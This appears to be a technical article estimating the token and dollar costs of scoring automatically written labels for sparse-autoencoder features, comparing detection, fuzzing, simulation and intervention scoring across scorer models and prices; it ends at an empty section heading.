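# The cost of scoring automated feature labels, and the choice of scorer model

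## What is being scored, and what has to be paid for?

Automated interpretability methods use one language model to describe the inside of another. Researchers split a model's internal activity into many components and have a second language model write a short description of each. To test a description, they give it to a language model and measure how well that model predicts where the component is active. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a small model by current standards. Most of the descriptions scored poorly, so researchers can't easily skip the test. When OpenAI announced the work, it listed as a limitation that the procedure was "quite compute intensive", and researchers now want to test millions of components rather than a few hundred thousand.

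### Features and dictionaries

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, its activations. Most neurons, the single entries in that list, respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe even though they are the obvious unit to choose. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Even a very good model could not write a short description that fits such a neuron.

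The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a model has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each one as a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. Such a direction is called a *feature*. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, and their small overlaps do little harm as long as only a few directions are in use at once. That condition seems to hold for language. The announcement of Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public set of interpretability tools, gives the example of a model that represents relativity when asked about Einstein, but probably not when writing about omelettes.

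To find features, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network with two parts. The encoder takes the activations x at one token and computes a strength f for every feature, with most strengths equal to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Here d₁ is the direction of feature 1, b is a fixed offset and F is the number of features. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The F features form the *dictionary*. They have no names because nobody specifies in advance what each one should represent.

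The researcher picks F before training, so dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on a single layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, which is less than 0.001 per cent of the largest dictionary (calculated from their figures). In that dictionary, 65 per cent of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens and so were not worth describing, which leaves about 12 million that did fire (also calculated). Gemma Scope holds more than 30 million features across over 400 autoencoders, and its successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers every layer of models with up to 27 billion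 parameters.

A feature can activate strongly or weakly. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, one feature's strongest activations are nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones include similar bridges and other tourist attractions. A description based only on the strongest activations would leave out the weaker ones.

### One feature, from corpus to score

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that much later work uses, partly because the code is available as a library, Delphi. The pipeline uses up to three language models. The *subject model* is the one under study, the *explainer* writes a description of each feature, and the *scorer* tests that description. The description is the *label*, though papers also call it an explanation or interpretation.

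The subject model first reads a sample of text, 10 million tokens in this case. The autoencoder converts the model's activations into feature strengths, and the software stores where each feature fired and how strongly. For each feature, the software picks 40 *contexts* (32-token passages) in which the feature is active and shows them to the explainer with the active tokens marked. The explainer returns a label. The scorer then receives the label with other contexts and has to identify those in which the feature is active.

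Paulo and colleagues include a worked example in the scorer's instructions. The label is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The correct answer is 1, for active, for a context that mentions "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski", and 0 for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. It is also 0 for a context that mentions "LSU defensive end Isaiah Washington", although a defensive end is a football position. Yet a passage that names a tackle and a guard, but no tight end, counts as active. A careful reader who had only the label could easily get these last two wrong. The score depends on how much of the feature's behaviour the dozen-word label captures and on how well the scorer reads the label.

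A label can be too broad or too narrow. A July 2024 blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it matches many inactive contexts as well as every active one. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't". A thorough test needs many inactive contexts to detect labels that are too broad and many varied active contexts to detect those that are too narrow, and the scorer has to read them all.

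### What the scorer sees and what it returns

*Simulation* is the original method of Bills and colleagues. The scorer takes the label and a context and predicts an activation for every token, typically on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

There are two ways to get those predictions. In *all-at-once simulation*, the scorer processes the context in a single pass, and the researcher reads the prediction for each token from the *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the possible next tokens. Some companies do not return log-probabilities for prompt text, so their customers have to use *token-by-token simulation*, which obtains a separate prediction for each token and involves far more text. Papers do not always make clear which procedure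 they mean by "simulation". *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) defines the score token by token, but the simulation prompt in its appendix instructs the scorer to give one number per text, which is a much shorter answer.

In *detection*, the scorer is given the label and several whole contexts, and returns a 1 or a 0 for each, as in the football case. It does not have to identify which token activates the feature. Researchers usually summarise the results as an accuracy or as the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. EleutherAI used *balanced accuracy*, the mean of the accuracy on active contexts and the accuracy on inactive ones, because its test had 50 active contexts and only 20 inactive. A scorer that always returned 1 would be right on 71 per cent of that set, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as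 chance.

In *fuzzing*, the scorer also receives a label and contexts and returns a list of ones and zeros, but each context has some tokens between markers, and the scorer judges whether those tokens are the ones the label describes. The Gronkowski passage is correct with "tight end" marked, while the passage about the defensive end is incorrect with "defensive" and "to the" marked. EleutherAI makes the incorrect versions by marking random inactive tokens in a context where the feature is active, so the scorer cannot rely on the general topic.

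*Intervention scoring* tests how a feature affects the subject model's output. The subject model continues a piece of text twice, once normally and once with the feature changed, and the scorer computes the log-probability of the label given each continuation. The more the change raises this log-probability, the better the score. Paulo and colleagues devised the method for features such as one that makes the subject model produce words about reputation but whose active contexts have no simple description.

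They also tried two other ways to separate active from inactive contexts. Surprisal scoring measures whether the label makes a context easier for the scorer to predict. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the label and the contexts into vectors and compares them, without a written answer.

### Tokens, prices and the cost formula

Companies that sell access to a language model through an API, an interface for other programs, charge by the token. Output tokens, the text that the model writes, usually cost more than input tokens, the text that it reads. This is because a model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time, with another pass through the whole network for each. The price gap varies by seller. The costs that Paulo and colleagues published imply prices of about $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for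 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but $0.34 and $0.39 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (calculated from their token counts).

Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Llama and run it on a rented graphics processor (GPU). Delphi supports both local models and APIs, according to EleutherAI's documentation. GPUs are rented by the hour, so the price per token is the hourly rent divided by the number of tokens processed in that hour, and it doubles if the GPU sits half idle. EleutherAI timed a compressed Llama 3 70B on a single NVIDIA A6000 card at 4.3 seconds for one detection or fuzzing prompt with five contexts. At that speed, if the prompts run one after another, a feature with 70 test contexts would take about a minute, and a dictionary of 131,072 features would take about three months. Software that processes many prompts together on the same card shortens the time and lowers the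 price per token. Running the model oneself also gives access to its log-probabilities, which API sellers may withhold.

For either route the cost of scoring one feature is:

**cost per feature = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price**

**input tokens = number of prompts × (fixed instructions and examples + label + contexts)**

The number of prompts per feature is the number of contexts per feature divided by the number of contexts per prompt. The number of output tokens is the number of prompts times the length of an answer in tokens. On a rented GPU, the hourly rent determines the price of both input and output tokens.

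A researcher can change five quantities that affect the total cost of scoring. The number of *contexts per feature* varies even for a single method. For detection, van der Ben and colleagues used 20, EleutherAI 70, and Paulo and colleagues 200 when they compared ways of writing labels. With the same prompts and the same scorer, 200 contexts cost ten times as much as 20. *Contexts per prompt* matters because every prompt repeats the instructions and worked examples, which make up about 70 per cent of detection's input in Paulo and colleagues' count, with five contexts to a prompt. Putting more contexts in each prompt lowers the cost because this text is repeated less often. Prefix caching also lowers it, because the server keeps its computation for the identical opening of many prompts and reuses it. *Answer length* is a handful of tokens for a list of ones and zeros, and many more if the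 scorer writes out a number for each token or reasons before it answers. The *scorer's price* multiplies everything else. The *share of features scored* changes the total cost but not the cost per feature.

The formula leaves out two other expenses, one of which is writing the labels. Paulo and colleagues estimate that this costs $200 per million features, against about $5,900 for testing the labels by detection on 100 contexts each, both with Llama. The $200 looks too low, because forty contexts of 32 tokens would cost about $435 per million features at the Llama price their paper implies, before adding any instructions. But even if writing the labels cost several times the stated figure, testing them would cost more.

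The other is collecting activations, which happens once per dictionary and serves every feature and every method that works from stored contexts. (Intervention scoring also needs fresh text from the subject model for each feature.) For a dictionary of 131,072 features, collecting activations over 10 million tokens works out to 76 tokens per feature, while detection on 100 contexts takes around 17,000 input tokens per feature, usually on a larger model. The proportions reverse for a small sample. The example command in the documentation of EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability* package also collects activations over 10 million tokens, but it labels only 100 features, which is 100,000 tokens per feature. The subject model there is tiny, so those tokens take little compute, but with a large subject model, scoring fewer features would lower the total cost by much less than the sample size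 suggests.

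## How many tokens and dollars do simulation, detection and fuzzing take per feature?

Paulo and colleagues published the most complete token count, and papers from late 2026 still rely on it. They calculated how many tokens each method needs to test one label on 100 contexts, then priced those tokens for two scorer models.

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Llama 3.1 70B, per 100,000 features | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per 100,000 features |
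|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| All-at-once simulation | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Token-by-token simulation | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The dollar columns are out of date because they use 2024 prices. The token counts are less dated, since a budget of 100 contexts is still normal. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 active and 50 inactive contexts per feature.

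### Where the tokens go

Detection puts five contexts into each prompt, so 100 contexts take 20 prompts of about 850 tokens. The answer to each is a bracketed list of five digits, which comes to 12 tokens. Fuzzing works the same way with slightly longer prompts, about 980 tokens, because its worked examples carry markers and its instructions have to explain them. (These and the other per-prompt and per-context figures are calculated from the table.)

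Detection reads 170 tokens per context, while all-at-once simulation reads about 1,050 and token-by-token simulation about 5,000. The all-at-once version writes almost nothing because the researcher takes the predictions from log-probabilities. The sellers of the leading closed models do not return these for prompt text, so the $31,500 in the Claude column is a hypothetical price. The token-by-token version writes 467 tokens per context, or nearly 15 for every token of a 32-token passage. A number from 0 to 10 takes only one or two tokens, so most of that output is probably formatting around the numbers.

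The dollar figures follow directly from the counts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. (Anthropic's 2025 price list shows $1.50 and $7.50 for batch jobs, which ran at half price.) For one feature that gives:

**detection: 17,000 × $3/million + 240 × $15/million = $0.0510 + $0.0036 = $0.0546**

**token-by-token simulation: 496,900 × $3/million + 46,700 × $15/million = $1.4907 + $0.7005 = $2.1912**

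Multiplying these by 100,000 gives $5,460 and $219,120, which match the published column after rounding. The other two rows also match. The figures in both columns include the full price of every input token, although a server could cache between 70 and 91 per cent of the input.

Converted to single features and to millions (calculated from the published costs), the same table reads:

| Method | Llama, one feature | Claude, one feature | Llama, a million features | Claude, a million features |
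|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.7 cents | 6.2 cents | $6,760 | $62,000 |
| Detection | 0.6 cents | 5.5 cents | $5,880 | $55,000 |
| All-at-once simulation | 3.6 cents | 31.5 cents | $36,000 | $315,000 |
| Token-by-token simulation | 18.7 cents | $2.19 | $187,000 | $2.2 million |

A research group could afford any of these methods for a few hundred features, but the choice starts to matter with a full dictionary. Scoring the roughly 12 million features that fired in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would have cost about $71,000 by detection with Llama and about $26 million by token-by-token simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (calculated).

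Paulo and colleagues describe fuzzing and detection as at least five times cheaper than all-at-once simulation and about 30 times cheaper than token-by-token simulation. The 30-fold figure fits Llama's prices, at which token-by-token simulation costs 28 times as much as fuzzing and 32 times as much as detection. At Claude's prices the ratios are 35 and 40, because Claude's output tokens were much more expensive than its input tokens and token-by-token simulation is the only method that produces much output. Output makes up about a third of that method's cost at Claude's prices and about a tenth at Llama's (ratios and shares are calculated).

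They also suggest comparing detection or fuzzing with Llama to simulation with Claude, on the grounds that Claude simulates better than Llama but does the two simpler tasks about equally well. Detection with Llama is about 370 times cheaper than token-by-token simulation with Claude (calculated). That comparison is fair for someone who would otherwise have paid for the best simulation available, but the cheaper model accounts for a factor of about 12, and the method for only the remaining factor of 32.

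### The measurements of July 2024

EleutherAI published earlier figures in the July 2024 blog post. Its team counted the tokens and timed a compressed Llama 3 70B on one A6000 card, then calculated what the same tokens would cost with two commercial models.

| Task | Input tokens | Output tokens | Seconds | GPT-4o mini, per million features | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per million features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
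| Writing a label | 963 | 30 | 3.1 | $160 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing | 778 | 12 | 4.3 | $125 | $2,540 |
| Simulation | 24,075 | 1,598 | 73.9 | $4,700 | $96,000 |

The figures in the scoring rows are much lower than those of Paulo and colleagues because they cover only five contexts per feature, the number in a single detection prompt. The dollar columns also cover only one prompt per feature. At Claude's prices, 778 input tokens and 12 output tokens cost about a quarter of a cent, or about $2,500 per million features, which is close to the published $2,540.

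Scaled up to 100 contexts, EleutherAI's token counts agree well with the later ones. Twenty detection prompts take 15,600 input and 240 output tokens, compared with 17,000 and 240 in the later counts. Simulation takes 481,500 input and 32,000 output tokens, which is close to the later count for token-by-token simulation and far from the one for all-at-once simulation (calculated). EleutherAI's "simulation" is therefore the more expensive token-by-token kind, and its table has no row for the cheaper all-at-once kind.

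Simulation took 17 times as long as detection, but the token counts are a better basis for comparing the methods. EleutherAI ran simulation with Outlines, a library that forces a model's answer into a fixed format, in this case JSON, so that programs can always read it. Before the model writes each token, Outlines rules out every token that would break the format. EleutherAI says this extra work made simulation "notably slower".

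The forced output format can't be the whole reason for the 17-fold gap. Simulation wrote 133 times as many tokens as detection, and a model generates its tokens one after another. The card generated about 22 tokens a second during simulation and about 10 when writing labels (calculated), although it may have been handling several simulation prompts at once. The short tasks also seem to carry considerable fixed overhead, since detection took longer than writing a label despite reading and writing less. EleutherAI measured the gap with one software set-up on one card and did not publish a run without Outlines, so we can't tell how much of it comes from the forced format and how much from the longer answers.

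### The $1,300 headline and the 150-fold saving

The same post opens with the claim that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for "prior methods".

Writing a label with Claude and scoring it on five contexts costs $3,400 plus $2,540 per million features, or $8,910 for 1.5 million. That is within 5 per cent of the published Claude figure, so the figure covers one label and one scoring prompt per feature. If the Llama figure covers the same tokens, it implies a price of about $0.49 per million tokens, which is plausible for the time. The post includes no calculation for the $200,000. Simulation with Claude on five contexts would cost $144,000 for 1.5 million features, or about $149,000 with the labels included (calculated).

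Five contexts make a very small test. If three of them are active, they cover at most three of the ten activation deciles from which EleutherAI drew its active examples. EleutherAI's experiments used 70 contexts per feature for each method. At the implied Llama price, detection on 70 contexts would raise the cost for 1.5 million features from $1,300 to about $8,800, and fuzzing on another 70 would bring it to about $17,000. Detection alone on 100 contexts, the number in Paulo and colleagues' table, would cost about $12,000. The cost of simulation also grows with the number of contexts. With Claude, it would rise from $144,000 to about $2.9 million on 100 contexts (all calculated).

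Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, repeat the $1,300 and $200,000 figures and describe the saving as approximately 150-fold. They correctly credit it to detection scoring and open models together, but a reader could easily attribute it to the scoring method alone. By the headline figures, the cost falls roughly 24-fold from $200,000 to $8,500, then roughly another 6.5-fold to $1,300 when Llama replaces Claude.

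Detection costs 38 times less than simulation when both use the same model, whether Claude or GPT-4o mini (calculated from EleutherAI's token table). This is a better measure of the method than even the 24-fold difference between $200,000 and $8,500, because the $8,500 includes the cost of the labels and the $200,000 has no stated basis.

Correcting the number of contexts from five to 100 leaves the 38-fold difference between the methods unchanged, because both need twenty times as many tokens. The saving on the whole job does change, because each feature still needs only one label. With Claude, labelling plus detection is 17 times cheaper than labelling plus simulation at five contexts, and 35 times cheaper at 100 (calculated). Using five contexts therefore understates the relative saving, and also makes the total cost look about ten times too small. Comparing the $12,000 for 100 contexts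 with the old $200,000 gives a 16-fold saving, but this is misleading because only the $12,000 has been corrected, and the size of the test behind the $200,000 is unknown.

These ratios don't apply to a researcher who can read log-probabilities and so can use all-at-once simulation. Detection saves a factor of about six over that method. Zhang and Wang also give a figure of "approximately 5× fewer tokens" in the caption to a table that reproduces EleutherAI's counts, but those counts differ by a factor of 32 (calculated). Five is about right for all-at-once simulation, which isn't in the table.

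### Writing the label and testing it

The $200 per million features that Paulo and colleagues give for writing labels looks too low, since the explainer's 40 contexts alone (1,280 tokens at $0.34 per million) would cost $435 per million features. The prompt also contains instructions and worked examples. If these take 397 tokens, as EleutherAI measured for its own labelling prompt, and the label takes another 30, the total is about $580 per million features. The list of activation strengths after each context would add more. At GPT-4o mini's price of $0.15 per million tokens, the 1,280 tokens would cost $192, so Paulo and colleagues may have estimated the $200 at a lower price than the one in the scoring table. At $580, writing a label costs about a tenth as much as testing it by detection on 100 contexts, instead of a thirtieth. Apart from the $200, the costs and ratios here are calculated.

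Some prompts for writing labels cost much more, though. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) proposes a structured notation for labels and also includes costs for ordinary methods. With GPT-4o mini, at full price without caching, labeling a dictionary of about 25,000 GPT-2 features would cost $54 with one common prompt and $68 with another, or $2,200 to $2,700 per million features. Detection on 100 contexts with the same model and prices would cost about as much as writing the labels, at roughly $2,700 per million features (calculated).

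Writing labels usually costs less than testing them, but it can cost more with a strong explainer. Labels in the structured notation would cost $65 for the same dictionary with GPT-4o mini and $1,088 with the larger GPT-4o. A group that wrote its labels with GPT-4o and tested them by detection with GPT-4o mini would spend about 16 times as much on writing as on testing (calculated). Few would do this for a whole dictionary, but it would be sensible for a few thousand important features.

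Labelling with an agent costs even more. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a model proposes a label, tests it on new text and revises it. This takes 13 calls and about 17,000 tokens per feature, as many tokens as detection reads for 100 contexts. With GPT-4o mini it costs $0.006 per feature, 34 times as much as writing a label in one go. That implies a cost of about $180 per million features for one-shot labelling (calculated), close to EleutherAI's estimate of $160 for the same model. The agent's $6,000 per million features is more than twice the cost of detection with that model, but part of it pays for testing the labels against real activations.

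Testing a label costs more than writing it when the explainer gets a short prompt and the scorer gets 100 contexts, as in the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues. If the scorer simulates token by token, testing costs more under nearly any arrangement. At GPT-4o mini's prices, token-by-token simulation costs about $103,000 per million features (calculated), well above the cost of any of these ways of writing labels with the same model.

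### The same counts at late-2026 prices

Prices for commercial models now change within months. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by roughly 80 per cent in July 2026, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). Scoring 100,000 features by detection with that model would have cost about $1,800 before the cut and $370 after it (calculated).

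Recent papers use both proprietary and open models as scorers. van der Ben and colleagues used Google's Gemini Flash for all their scoring. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, to test each other's labels. Zhang and Wang used a small open Mistral model as their main judge and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a check. The closest counterparts to the 2024 models on OpenAI's current price list are GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens, and GPT-6 Sol, at $2 and $10. Costbench, a price-tracking site, confirmed the Luna price on 10 October 2026 in *OpenAI API Usage Pricing*.

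Every figure in the table is calculated from these prices and the token counts of Paulo and colleagues, for 100,000 features with 100 contexts each, without discounts.

| Method | GPT-4o mini, 2024 | GPT-6 Luna, late 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | GPT-6 Sol, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $309 | $208 | $6,250 | $4,170 |
| Detection | $269 | $182 | $5,460 | $3,640 |
| All-at-once simulation | $1,570 | $1,050 | $31,500 | $21,000 |
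| Token-by-token simulation | $10,300 | $7,300 | $219,000 | $146,000 |

In each tier, the cost has fallen by only about a third in two years, although the models have improved greatly. Anthropic's prices have fallen similarly. Cached input to Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $0.10 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal rate, so normal input costs $2, compared with $3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Different models also divide text into tokens differently, so the token counts could change somewhat. The all-at-once row again assumes access to log-probabilities, whether or not the seller offers it.

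The ratios between methods survive almost unchanged, because they don't depend on the level of prices. Only the gap between output and input prices matters. If r is the output price divided by the input price, and the counts are in thousands of tokens, then:

**cost of token-by-token simulation ÷ cost of detection = (496.9 + 46.7r) ÷ (17.0 + 0.24r)**

For Llama in the original table, r was about 1.15 and the ratio was 32. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and both GPT-6 models, r is 5 and the ratio is 40. For GPT-5.6 Luna, r is 6 and the ratio is 42. If output were free, the ratio would be 29. All-at-once simulation costs between 5.7 and 6.2 times as much as detection over the same range of r (calculated).

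Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers. It writes no text and its output is free, while input costs $0.042 per million tokens. For simulation, Jev answers a separate question about every token, and each question repeats the rating scale. Each token scored therefore takes 69 input tokens with a two-level scale and 165 with a ten-level scale. On 100 contexts, Chen puts detection at $58 per 100,000 features and simulation at $931 with the two-level scale or $2,222 with the ten-level scale. Simulation thus costs 16 or 38 times as much as detection (calculated), even though Jev works quite differently from a chat model.

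Chen compares these costs with the Llama estimates of Paulo and colleagues and finds detection ten times cheaper with Jev, at $58 against $588. Much of that difference is due to the age of the Llama estimates. Jev is only about three times cheaper (calculated) than GPT-6 Luna, which costs $182. Chen also projects how long 100,000 features would take with only 640 tokens of context per feature and the two-level scale. With eight requests running at once, simulation would take about 37 hours and detection four.

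A scorer that reasons before it answers could change the ratios. Sellers bill reasoning tokens as output, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* model page lists support for them. If GPT-6 Luna wrote 200 reasoning tokens before each of detection's 20 answers, its output would rise from 240 to 4,240 tokens per feature, and the bill for 100,000 features would rise from $182 to $382 (calculated). The token counts from Paulo and colleagues apply only to a scorer that returns just the list of answers.

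Actual bills suggest that the length of written answers is easy to underestimate. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a model that predicts the shapes of biological molecules, and uses a language model to judge each feature in a written answer. Judging 141 features cost $28.76, or about 20 cents each. At that rate, the full dictionary of 2,048 features would cost roughly $420. The judge's output was 2.2 times as long as an earlier estimate, which was based on a run where the features were easy to interpret and the answers were short. Most of the 141 features were ambiguous, and the judge kept writing until it reached the length limit.

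Local runs can also take longer than estimated. Chen ran Jev's token-by-token procedure with two open 8-billion-parameter models on 400 neurons, using both real and shuffled labels. The job took about 21 hours of GPU time, compared with an estimate of one to six hours.

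## What does intervention scoring cost?

Unlike detection, fuzzing and simulation, intervention scoring has to run the subject model again for every feature. Paulo and colleagues left the method out of their cost table, but their appendix gives enough settings to estimate its cost.

A label can predict where a feature is active and still be useless for predicting what the feature does. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found this in GPT-2 XL neurons labelled by Bills and colleagues. For concepts such as numbers or locations, they took the neurons with the best-scoring labels, replaced their activations with values from a different prompt, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match that prompt. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as neurons picked at random. The test uses few tokens, but a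 person has to design the tasks for each concept, which is impractical for a whole dictionary.

### From prompt to score

Paulo and colleagues automated the test. For each feature, they take 40 passages of 64 tokens in which the feature is active, from weakly to strongly. They use ten to write the label and 30 to score it. They cut each passage off at the first token where the feature fires, so that the feature has not already influenced the text.

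The subject model then continues each of the 30 prompts by up to eight tokens, once without steering (the clean continuation) and once with it. To steer the model, the software adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at the last prompt token and every token after it.

The scorer, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 without chat training, reads a continuation followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of". The researcher records the log-probability that it gives to the label as the next words. The score is the average difference between the steered and the clean text:

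**S = E_x [ E_i log p(z | i) − E_g log p(z | g) ]**

Here z is the label, x is a prompt, i is a steered continuation of x, g is a clean one, and E is an average. In practice each prompt gets one continuation of each kind. If the label's log-probability averages −10 after clean text and −8 after steered text, S is 2, and the label is about 7.4 times (e²) as probable after steered text. Unlike accuracy, S has no fixed maximum.

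The strength of the steering matters because a hard enough push makes almost any feature easy to describe. A model that repeats one word whatever the prompt is trivial to label. Using the same multiplier for every feature would not solve this, since a push that barely affects one feature's output may wreck another's. Paulo and colleagues therefore hold the effect constant. They measure it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

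**strength = E_x [ Σ_t p_clean(t | x) × log( p_clean(t | x) / p_steered(t | x) ) ]**

The sum runs over every possible next token t. For each feature, a binary search adjusts the multiplier until the divergence is within 10 per cent of a target. Features are compared only with others that have the same target.

### Tokens per feature

The table estimates the cost of scoring one feature at one strength. All figures are calculated, assuming full-length prompts, ten steps in the binary search, and 250 tokens for each text the scorer reads, including about 150 tokens of worked examples.

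| Step | Model | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean continuations | Subject | 30 × (64 + 8) | 2,160 |
| Search for the strength | Subject | 10 × 30 × 64 | 19,200 |
| Steered continuations | Subject | 30 × (64 + 8) | 2,160 |
| Reading both texts with the label | Scorer | 60 × 250 | 15,000 |
| Total | | | 38,520 |

Detection on 100 contexts takes about 17,000 tokens, so intervention scoring takes a little over twice as many. At the 2024 price per token for Llama 3.1 70B, scoring 100,000 features would cost about $1,300 with intervention scoring and $588 with detection. But both models in the experiment were much smaller, with 8 billion parameters in the scorer and 9 billion in the subject, Gemma 2 9B. If the price per token is proportional to the number of parameters, intervention scoring would cost about $160 and detection with an 8-billion-parameter scorer about $67, so intervention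 scoring would still cost a little over twice as much (all calculated).

The search uses half of the tokens, and prefix caching would avoid most of them. Steering starts at the last prompt token, so with caching each search step processes only one new token per prompt, which reduces the search from 19,200 tokens to 300. Caching also reduces the tokens needed for the steered continuations. This cuts the subject model's total from 23,520 tokens to about 2,700, and the cost of scoring 100,000 features from $160 to about $70 (calculated).

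These costs assume that the graphics card is fully used. This requires software that steers many features at once by adding a different direction to each text in a batch.

### What can be shared between features

If every feature used the same prompts, one set of clean continuations would serve the whole dictionary. That would save only 2,160 of the 38,520 tokens, because the scorer would still have to read each clean text with each new label. It would also change the test, because Paulo and colleagues draw the prompts from each feature's own active contexts. They can therefore reuse clean text across strengths but not across features.

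Steered text is specific to one feature and one strength, so a second strength needs a new search, 30 new continuations and 30 new readings. Without any reuse, that adds about 28,900 tokens (calculated).

The subject model's size hardly affects the cost of detection, which runs that model only for the initial pass over the corpus. With a 70-billion-parameter subject, intervention scoring would cost about $860 per 100,000 features, or about $150 with caching. Detection with Llama 3.1 70B would stay at $588 (calculated at the 2024 price).

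Access to the subject model limits intervention scoring more than price does. The method requires loading the model's weights and changing its activations while it generates text, which an ordinary API does not allow. Detection needs the same access only once, to collect activations. After that, anyone with the stored contexts can test a new label through an API. Intervention scoring can also reuse old steered text to test a new label, but only if the model's owner generated and saved that text for the feature.

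### What the extra runs found

Paulo and colleagues ran the method on features from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Features of the trained autoencoder scored higher than those of an autoencoder with random weights, especially under stronger steering. The explainer's labels also scored higher than labels shuffled among the features. So the score depends both on the feature having a describable effect and on the label matching that effect.

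Intervention scores correlated slightly negatively with fuzzing scores. The feature that promotes words about reputation, for example, had a detection score of 0.6, not far above chance. A group that discarded every feature with a low detection or fuzzing score would lose features like this one.

Each test had its own labels. For fuzzing, the explainer saw contexts where the feature was active. For intervention scoring, it saw the next tokens that became more probable when the feature was amplified. The correlation is therefore evidence about which features have a simple description of either kind, and doesn't show that one label does well on one test and badly on the other. It also depends on the layer. In early layers, intervention scores were uniformly low, so they correlated little with fuzzing scores. The correlation was also weak in layer 41, which Paulo and colleagues could not explain.

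### A multiple-choice test

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the log-probability with a choice among three sets of text. The subject model continues three short openings, such as "I think", by up to 25 tokens at each of four settings of the feature, which gives 12 texts. Two settings are positive and two are negative, chosen to produce KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. Repeating the procedure with two random features gives two more sets. A judge model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads the label and all 36 texts and has to pick the set produced with the labelled feature, which random guessing would get right a third of the time.

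The judge reads roughly 1,700 tokens per feature, a tenth of what detection reads. Any chat model can serve as the judge because the task needs no log-probabilities. The subject model writes at most 900 tokens. Because every feature uses the same openings, one feature's texts could also serve as another's random set, which would reduce the new text to 300 tokens per feature (calculated).

The test is inexpensive, but it gives each label only a pass or a fail. A third of useless labels would pass by chance, so one result is weak evidence about a single label, and the test is better suited to comparing ways of writing labels over many features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "fairly noisy" and used 4,160 features for Gemma 2 2B alone.

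Ordinary labels, written from active contexts, passed 49.2 per cent of the time for features in that model's residual stream, the main channel that carries activations between layers. Labels written from the tokens that the feature promotes passed 55 to 57 per cent of the time, and labels that joined all the descriptions passed 66.9 per cent of the time. If the judge either recognises the right set or guesses at random, it recognised the right set for about 24 per cent of the ordinary labels and 50 per cent of the joined ones (calculated). Ordinary labels for features in the model's MLP layers, the blocks between its attention layers, passed 35.1 per cent of the time, barely above chance.

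Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that output-based labels do better on this test across all models, but their results include an exception. On the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary labels passed 71.8 per cent of the time, level with one output-based method and well ahead of the other, which passed 64.2 per cent of the time.

Researchers still use the test, but on small samples. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write labels and tested it on 300 features per layer, with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge. On one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's labels passed 76 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for labels by GPT-5. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the six-point difference ran from 0 to 12 points, so 300 features were too few to settle which labels were better.

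### Causal scores without steered text

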